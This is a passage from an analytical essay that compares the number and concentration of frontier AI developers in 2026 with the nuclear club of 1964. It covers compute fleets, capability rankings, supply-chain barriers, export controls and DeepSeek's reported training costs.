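The count depends heavily on how far behind the leader a company can be and still qualify. Only two companies are within five points of the leader, but eight are within eight points. DeepSeek and Meta miss the seven-point cutoff by a third of a point, but Epoch's 90 per cent ranges for their scores are each about four points wide, so we can't tell from the data which side of the cutoff they belong on.

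A different index gives a smaller group. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On 27 October no other developer had scored above 50. Three companies, all American, are within ten points of the leading score.

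The two snapshots are three months apart, and a developer's ranking can change a lot in that time. In Epoch's August data, Google's best score came from a Flash model, its cheaper line, and was slightly below Moonshot's. On 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and took first place on the other index. A developer between large releases can look weaker than it is. Neither index covers models that a company uses internally but has not released.

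The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of the index. Followers that had tuned their models to public questions would do worse on private ones. The new tests are also harder, which can separate models that had similar scores near the top. Either effect could widen the gap, so the change is weak evidence that the followers had fallen back.

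Even the ranking of the leading models depends on the effort setting the tester uses. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it ties with its rivals at 62 at a lower setting.

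### Fleet size and past records

A third test is how much compute a developer can use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 five developers each used more than 600,000 H100-equivalents: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch thinks these five had the most compute of any AI developers. But it has so far studied only American companies, because its researchers know that industry better, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the leading Chinese developers should in principle be included.

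Fleet size indicates what a developer might do next as well as what it has already released. But it is only a rough guide to training, because the same chips also serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. A fixed fleet threshold also goes out of date as quickly as a fixed training threshold. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's fleet was about 103,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had two years later.

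The December 2025 estimates are becoming outdated. Anthropic ranked third then but may have moved up since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The strictest test counts only developers that have held the capability record. Epoch AI's data include 18 models that set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026, of which 13 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. The lead has since moved among the same companies. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* and later rankings show that Google led the Artificial Analysis index for about two weeks after 28 October, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

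Setting a record is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear test, because it happens on a specific date and the developer keeps the credit for it. A criterion based on records therefore needs a time limit, or a company that stopped training models in 2024 would still count as a frontier developer. With a limit of about a year, all three companies still qualify. But this criterion is much stricter than the one for the nuclear club, which included France even though it never had the world's most powerful bomb.

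### The count in late 2026

| Test | Threshold and date | Companies that pass | Number of companies | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP, 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance have the hardware; others probably pass | At least 8 | At least 2 |
| Capability (Epoch) | Within 7 points, August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI | 6 | 2 |
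| Capability (Artificial Analysis) | Within 10 points, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 | 1 |
| Compute fleet | 600,000 H100-equivalents, December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 | 1 |
| Capability record | Held in roughly the past year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pass all five tests. SpaceXAI passes three, Meta two, and Moonshot and Alibaba one each. The number of frontier developers is therefore between three and about eight. Five is a reasonable middle figure and matches the nuclear club of 1964, but that match depends on how one defines a frontier developer.

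The country column lists each developer under its parent company's home country. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, counts as American because the American government has more influence than the British government over Google as a whole, and Google owns the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, which would add one country to every row.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes AI as a bipolar world led by the United States and China. That description fits the looser tests better than the strict ones, which no Chinese company passes. It also fits the count of notable models, a much broader category than frontier models. Stanford HAI reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch's staff choose these models for technical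 advances, historical significance or citations. They counted three from Meta that year, the same number as from the University of Illinois.

### Hard cases

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. If frontier developers had to own their hardware, the definition would exclude the developer with the highest-scoring model of November 2026 and include cloud companies with no frontier model of their own. Counting the renters makes more sense, because they decide what to train and keep the resulting model. American allies that hosted American nuclear weapons in the 1960s differed from these renters because the United States kept control of the warheads.

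Renting still leaves a developer dependent on others. A cloud company can raise its prices or give its capacity to someone else when a contract ends. Some suppliers are also rivals. For example, SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A developer inside a large company, meanwhile, may have to share its parent's compute. Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other products, so Google DeepMind cannot use all of it.

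Meta is the clearest case of a developer whose models rank lower than its computing resources would suggest. It had almost a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than SpaceXAI and not far short of Anthropic. In early September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 model came third on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), though only Meta's partners had access to the version tested. In November, its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on the new version of the index, 21 points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta has the means to train frontier models, but whether its released models are at the frontier depends on which index is used and in which month.

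Moonshot, a Beijing company, is the strongest Chinese candidate. It was third in Epoch's August data, and in October its Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index. But the model's overall score on the index was 46, which was 12 points below the leader at the time and 19 below the score Fable 5.2 received two weeks later. The gap was widest in the sciences and in expert knowledge. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and the best model scored 63 per cent.

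DeepSeek and Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, are further from the frontier on the same index. Both had a model that scored 32 in October, the highest score for any model whose weights were already public. Xiaomi, a phone maker, also publishes the weights of its models, so any released Xiaomi model in that comparison scored 32 or less. DeepSeek did better on Epoch's index, where it nearly qualified in August. If members must be within six months of the best model, Moonshot and Alibaba have a reasonable claim, DeepSeek has a weaker one, and Z.ai and Xiaomi have none on this evidence.

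Mistral, a French company, is the only European developer in Epoch's recent data with a model above GPT-4's original score. In August, its Mistral Medium 3.5 was 20 points below the leader and scored about as high as OpenAI's o1 had in December 2024. Mistral may well be able to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since that takes only a few thousand chips. But it fails all the other tests, and a capability threshold low enough to include it would also include companies such as MiniMax, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, which all scored higher.

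### How equal the members are

The effective number of members, which takes unequal shares into account, can be worked out for both clubs. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 add up to 6,127,000 H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
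| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The squared shares sum to 0.222, and one divided by 0.222 is 4.5. Development is therefore about as concentrated among these five developers as it would be among four or five equal ones.

The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide up their chips. That uncertainty does not change the result much. Even if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, the effective number would still be about 3.6. Leaving out other developers matters more and makes the figure too low. Adding five Chinese companies with 200,000 H100-equivalents each, a number invented for illustration, would raise the effective number to about six.

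Nuclear stockpiles in 1964 were far less even. In the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the estimates are roughly 29,500 American warheads, 5,200 Soviet and 300 British, with fewer than ten for France and China combined. The American share of the total, about 35,000, was 0.843, the Soviet share 0.149 and the British share 0.009. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.73, so the effective number was about 1.4. The Soviet figure is the least certain, but even if it were wrong by half in either direction, the effective number would be between 1.2 and 1.5.

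Compute was thus spread much more evenly among the five AI developers than warheads were among the five nuclear states. In 1964 the United States had most of the warheads, the Soviet Union had most of the rest, and the other three states together had under one per cent. The two largest nuclear states could therefore negotiate over almost the entire world stockpile, as they later did. No two AI developers could do the same with compute, since the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together had just over half of the five developers' total.

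The contrast is smaller when the comparison is between countries. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of large groups of AI chips, at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Those shares give an effective number of countries of about 1.7, however the remaining tenth is divided. The figures cover all large clusters, including those that frontier developers do not use. They suggest that AI computing is fairly evenly divided among companies but almost as lopsided among countries as nuclear warheads were in 1964.

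Both calculations count equipment, which is an imperfect measure of what its owner can do. Warheads in 1964 ranged from small battlefield weapons to bombs that could destroy a large city, and many could not reach an enemy's homeland. Additional warheads also brought sharply diminishing returns. Britain had about one warhead for every hundred American ones, but could still have destroyed several Soviet cities. An effective number of 1.4 therefore understates how important Britain would have seemed to Soviet planners.

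An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed in simple arithmetic, but not how well its owner uses it. Companies also differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given capability. Meta had over four-fifths as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 its model scored 44 and Anthropic's scored 65. Moonshot, which is not in the compute estimates, scored slightly higher than Meta.

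## Barriers to entry: fissile material, AI chips and know-how

Meta has nearly as much compute as Anthropic but trails it by a wide margin, so chips alone do not make a company a frontier developer. A newcomer also needs money and skilled people, as did a state that wanted a bomb. Some barriers that looked decisive proved easy to get round, and the best example is the American attempt to monopolise uranium.

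### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves wanted to secure ore for the Manhattan Project and keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. He began with a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff read tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages. He also sent geologists around the world and collected information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and to thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fissile material. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the Manhattan Project hid the cost from Congress by transferring tens of millions of dollars to Groves's personal bank account.

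The Trust's most important gain was the exclusive right to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Canada's ore was also under friendly control, so only the third known source, the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, was out of reach. Germany held those mines until 1945. That year, Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves reported on 3 December 1945 that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium then being produced. He was more cautious about future supply. Sweden had 40 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits fit for early commercial mining, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had 65 per cent of the poorer deposits that might be mined in ten years or more. He accepted that complete control was impossible, but thought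 Soviet ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

The 97 per cent was a poor measure of the monopoly's security, because a government that wanted a bomb did not need a large share of world output. Groves considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project, so a newcomer needed only a few deposits that the Trust had missed or could not reach.

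At first the Soviet Union had very little uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes scattered, low-grade deposits in Central Asia from which uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new, even though Stalin headed the committee in charge. In the spring of 1945 the secret police, who had taken over the mines and staffed them with prisoners, counted 430 tons of available ore.

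The Soviet Union ended its uranium shortage through conquest. The Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in August 1945, according to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*. On 23 November, ten days before Groves reported his 97 per cent, Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of its uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman thinks the treaty may have been modelled on the Trust's agreement with Belgium, because Soviet intelligence, whose spies included the British diplomat Donald Maclean in Washington, knew about that agreement. The Red Army also occupied Saxony, just across the border, though nobody knew in August 1945 that it held the richest uranium deposits in Europe.

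By 1948 the Jáchymov mines employed nearly 8,000 people, almost half of them German prisoners of war. That year, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet Union had enough ore for industrial-scale production.

The monopoly failed partly because uranium was less scarce than Groves and most geologists had assumed, and partly because ore was a small part of the cost of a bomb. A mining company would not have mined most of these deposits, but a government could pay many times the normal price for uranium without adding much to the total cost. The Trust may still have gained the United States some time, since Mellor finds that the lack of uranium delayed the Soviet programme in the first years after the war.

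### Why fissile material took most of the effort

A state that had the ore still had nearly all the work to do. The Manhattan Project cost almost $2 billion and employed more than 130,000 people. Over 90 per cent of the money went on building factories and producing fissile material, and the rest on developing and making the weapons.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium weapon needs, and a plant has to separate it by a tiny difference in mass, repeating the process many times. In 1942 the Americans were still exploring several methods of producing fissile material. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes teams at Columbia University working on gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, a team at Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, and another in Chicago on reactors to make plutonium. The project already had enough ore to cover its expected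 needs until mid-1944, but it lacked a proven way to process it.

Later members of the nuclear club had to explore fewer routes to fissile material because the Americans had shown which ones worked. But they still could not buy finished fissile material for a weapon from any government.

### From lithography machine to data centre

AI hardware comes from a longer chain of specialised firms. It begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Developing them took several decades and billions of dollars.

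Chip factories (fabs) use these machines to make processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. Intel also has advanced fabs and has been trying to win outside customers for them.

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging, not the processors, as the bottlenecks on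 AI chip production in 2025, so the step with the fewest suppliers is not always the one that limits output.

AI chip design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most AI developers use, at over 90 per cent. That figure excluded Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, because they are not GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

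Most finished chips go to large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Specialist cloud companies and SpaceXAI also run large sites. Electricity comes from many suppliers, but a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, so the hard part is finding a site with enough grid capacity and getting permission to build there.

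| Step | Main suppliers at the most advanced level | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 1 |
| Fabrication of processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind in AI chips | 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | At least 5 |
| Large AI data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and others | At least 7 |
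| Electricity | Utilities and independent power companies | Many |

### Is the AI chain more concentrated than the nuclear one?

The table broadly supports Belfield's claim that many steps in the AI chain have one to three suppliers, at least for the steps before chip design. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield writes that many steps have only a single company, but Sastry and colleagues, whom he cites, wrote that this was true of some steps. In the table, only lithography has a single supplier.

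A bigger problem is that Belfield's comparison with 6 to 59 nuclear manufacturers sets the broad part of the nuclear supply chain against the narrow part of the AI one. Dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list include machine tools and vacuum pumps, which have many ordinary industrial customers. The closest AI equivalents would be electrical transformers and cooling equipment, which many companies also make. The narrowest part of the nuclear chain is fissile material, which no government openly sold for weapons between 1945 and 1964. The nearest exception was the Soviet Union, which helped China with its enrichment plant and then withdrew.

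Counting suppliers also doesn't show whether a newcomer can do without them. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built their own fissile material plants within about ten years of deciding to make a bomb. No frontier AI developer makes its own lithography machines or runs its own advanced fab. Even TSMC, which has spent more on advanced fabs than almost anyone, buys its lithography machines from ASML. Belfield's conclusion is right in this respect, and the AI supply chain is harder to replace than the nuclear one was.

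The few suppliers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment become a barrier to entry when a government tells them whom to refuse. A monopoly supplier that is willing to sell keeps nobody out, and ASML, TSMC and Nvidia all make their money by selling. Belfield points out that the suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last four governments have close ties to Washington, which makes American export controls possible and has prompted proposals to control chips by treaty.

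### How far a chip resembles a centrifuge

Chips resemble enrichment capacity most closely in how they limit speed. Sastry and colleagues say that a state's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, depends mainly on its enrichment capacity. The speed of a training run similarly depends on the number of chips. Training GPT-4 would take about eleven weeks on 10,000 H100 chips, but more than two years on 1,000. By then other developers would have more advanced models, whereas a state that took two extra years to enrich its uranium would still end up with a bomb.

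AI chips are a commercial product that a company with enough money can order, while the enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s were secret government facilities with no market price.

A developer can also rent chips, which Sastry and colleagues note is more common than owning them. No member of the nuclear club rented another state's enrichment plant to make its first bomb. Renting greatly lowers the cost of starting, because the cloud company has already paid for the building, power supply and hardware. Much compute could in principle be rented, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Renting makes entry easier for customers the cloud companies accept, but those companies can cut a customer off at any time, whereas the seller of a centrifuge cannot do so after delivery.

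Chips also go out of date, whereas weapons-grade uranium hardly decays over a human lifetime. Belfield argues that this makes chips hard to stockpile, since a developer that cannot buy new generations will fall behind within years or even months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a developer stopped buying for two years while its rivals kept pace with the market, the rivals would then be adding about six times as much compute each quarter as when it stopped. The developer could still use its old chips to train the kinds of models it had trained before, but it would lose its place near the frontier.

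Controls on chips are harder to police at borders than controls on uranium or plutonium, because chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Sastry and colleagues add that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. An inspector who finds a data centre does not know whether its chips are being used to train a frontier model or to recommend videos.

### What entry costs in 2026

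Competing at the frontier costs much more than a single training run. According to Epoch AI, projections from December 2025 imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion that year, including $4.1 billion on compute for training and research. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. If Anthropic is typical, its final runs in 2025 cost less than about $2 billion in total. A newcomer that budgeted only for a final run would therefore be unable to fund the experiments needed to decide what to train.

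The leaders' budgets have since grown several times over. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Its spending in those three months was more than twenty times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. These sums pay for serving customers as well as for research, so they overstate what a company would need just to train a frontier model. But customers also provide revenue to pay for the next model.

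Building the hardware requires even more money upfront. Epoch AI estimates the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. At that price, the five-gigawatt facility that Belfield imagined for a training run in 2030 would cost about $190 billion.

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in one year, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost (about $37 billion in 2025 prices). But the Manhattan Project was a greater burden on the economy. Its total cost equalled nearly 1 per cent of American output in 1945, while $50 billion is less than 0.2 per cent today. The first bomb was a large commitment even for the richest state in the world. A large, rich country could comfortably afford a frontier AI developer's budget, although it is huge for a company.

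For newcomers, it is more useful to compare the cheapest way into each club. The American estimate of 1963 put the cost of a basic capacity to make two plutonium bombs a year at no more than about $1.5 billion in today's prices. That would cover less than two weeks of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. A developer aiming to be six months behind the leader would need much less than OpenAI spends, and DeepSeek's low reported training costs suggest that imitation can be cheap. But the financial barriers are high for anyone who wants to stay at the frontier, contrary to the claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity* and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI has low barriers to entry.

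Investors have so far been willing to pay for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the largest developers are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Using Anthropic as a test case, it concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on these developers' growth. Anthropic is a favourable case, though, because investors could see its leading model and fast-growing revenue. Even the hyperscalers are stretched. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

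Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese state and large parent companies such as Alibaba can make up part of the difference in funding.

### American export controls and Chinese chips

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of AI chips above certain performance levels, along with the equipment and software needed to make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important equipment makers outside the United States, later added their own controls. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory.

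Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slower chips that it could still sell in China, such as the H800. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the weaker H20.

US policy on AI chip exports changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May before it took effect. In April the Trump administration began to require licences to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed, to approved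 Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules and began to consider applications case by case.

Separating uranium was just as difficult whoever was president, but a Chinese developer's access to the best chips depends partly on decisions in Washington and Beijing, which either government can change within months.

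Some chips have also got past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 90,000 chips. That is enough to train a model of GPT-4's size in less than two weeks, but less than a sixth of the smallest fleet among the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, and its estimates of Chinese compute exclude smuggled chips.

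China's AI chips are improving, but China struggles to make enough of them. Huawei designs the leading ones, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to press reports from September 2025. Each has roughly four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so the plan would add about 480,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Broadcom shipped about four times that many H100-equivalents for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Kessler had a policy to defend and Huawei's plan may have changed, but the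 gap would be large even if both figures were quite inaccurate.

China is also trying to remove the lithography bottleneck. According to press reports in December 2025, a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, though they thought building one would be very difficult. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency.

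The uranium monopoly's refusal to sell likewise gave the Soviet Union more reason to find its own supply. But chips are harder to replace than ore. A country with poor ore could mine more of it with little effect on the price of a bomb. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a developer that needs twice as many chips to do the same work pays much more. A prospector might find new ore within a year or two, whereas lithography machines require expertise that ASML and its suppliers built up over decades.

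Export controls have not kept Chinese companies away from the frontier entirely. In August 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba trailed the best model by about six months at most. One would expect this gap if the controls limited the size of Chinese chip fleets without preventing individual training runs, but also if Chinese companies simply had less revenue. Public data cannot separate the two explanations.

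### Design knowledge and engineering skill

In May 1964, five months before China's first nuclear test, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how well secrecy protected the bomb. The laboratory asked young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield. Three people, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, took part over the course of the project. They could use only unclassified sources, with basic computing and technical support. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test on paper and the laboratory sent back a result.

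The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons specialists apparently judged the design credible. The published summary is heavily censored, so outsiders cannot check how the specialists reached that judgement.

The result suggests that by the mid-1960s a small state could design a bomb without spies. It is weaker evidence about 1945, because governments had since declassified much nuclear physics and the physicists knew from the start that a bomb would work. Someone else also supplied their test results, which a new nuclear state would have had to produce itself. They never built anything or had to obtain fissile material. A working weapon would still have required specialised engineering and the plants that had consumed most of the Manhattan Project's budget.

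Stealing the American bomb design saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because it still had to find uranium and build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium.

AI began with much less secrecy than nuclear weapons. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which most current language models are based, and anyone could then use it. Sastry and colleagues note that the Google team had about as much data and computing power as other researchers, so the advance came from the idea. Yet although most of the knowledge was public, the first other groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a lot of computing power of their own or had received large grants from organisations that did.

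Since then the leading developers have published less, so newcomers have to learn more from experience. Published papers rarely explain how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which data to leave out, or which promising experiments fail at larger scale. A small number of people hold much of this knowledge. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. With revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, each company therefore had only a few thousand employees, compared with the Manhattan Project's 130,000.

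Those employees can leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In summer 2025, Meta recruited researchers from its main rivals by offering exceptionally high pay. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. By contrast, an American weapons scientist who took secrets to another country risked prison under the Atomic Energy Act.

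Mistral and Meta show the limits of hiring. Mistral's founders had worked at leading laboratories, but its models are far from the frontier. Meta had plenty of money and chips for its new recruits, but more than a year later its models were still well behind the leader's. Meta may need more time, but its record so far suggests that a company can hire skilled individuals faster than it can get them to work well together on a large training project.

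Theft could help a newcomer more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Fuchs passed on a bomb design, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Security may well have improved since. A stolen model would also become outdated quickly unless the thief could train its successor.

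### Which barrier binds

The binding barrier is the one that would still keep a newcomer out if it had everything else. For a state that had decided to build a bomb, that barrier was producing fissile material. The Livermore physicists had a design but no material, and the Soviet Union was in nearly the same position in 1945. A shortage of ore delayed the Soviet programme but did not stop it. Lack of money was an obstacle for poor countries such as Egypt, but the industrial countries that stayed out could have afforded a few bombs and chose not to build them.

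In AI, the main barrier differs among newcomers. For most companies in the United States and allied countries, including Mistral, it is money, because with enough of it they could rent chips and hire experienced people. Meta has the money and the chips, so it probably lacks the skill to use them as well as its rivals do. Chinese companies have shown considerable skill, but they have less revenue and cannot freely buy the best chips. Export controls probably constrain them more as the frontier advances, because a stock of chips large enough for this year's models will be too small for next year's.

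Both fields have high barriers to entry, but of different kinds. A state that wanted nuclear weapons had to build its own plants to produce fissile material, because nobody would sell it any, but it could then keep making bombs for decades. An AI developer can buy or rent nearly everything it needs if governments allow it, but it has to keep paying, and the cost of staying at the frontier has risen every year since 2023.

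## DeepSeek and the falling cost of catching up

Although staying at the frontier costs more every year, matching any particular model costs less and less. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this in the winter of 2024–25, when it released two models close to the best American ones and reported that the first had cost very little to train. Many people concluded that the barriers to frontier AI had fallen. On 27 January 2025, a week after the second model's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

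### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, training cost $5.576 million. Nearly all of that was for pre-training, and only about $10,000 was for post-training. DeepSeek finished pre-training in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

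DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run and excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart the final run from an earlier point, but gave no figure for attempts it had abandoned before that run. The figure uses a rental price to estimate the cost of the chips during those two months, so it leaves out what DeepSeek paid to have a large fleet available all year. It also leaves out salaries.

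DeepSeek's fleet was much bigger than one cluster. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times the reported cost of the run. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and many of the chips were probably H20s, which are far slower. If 30,000 were H20s, the fleet had the computing power of about 25,000 H100s, a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

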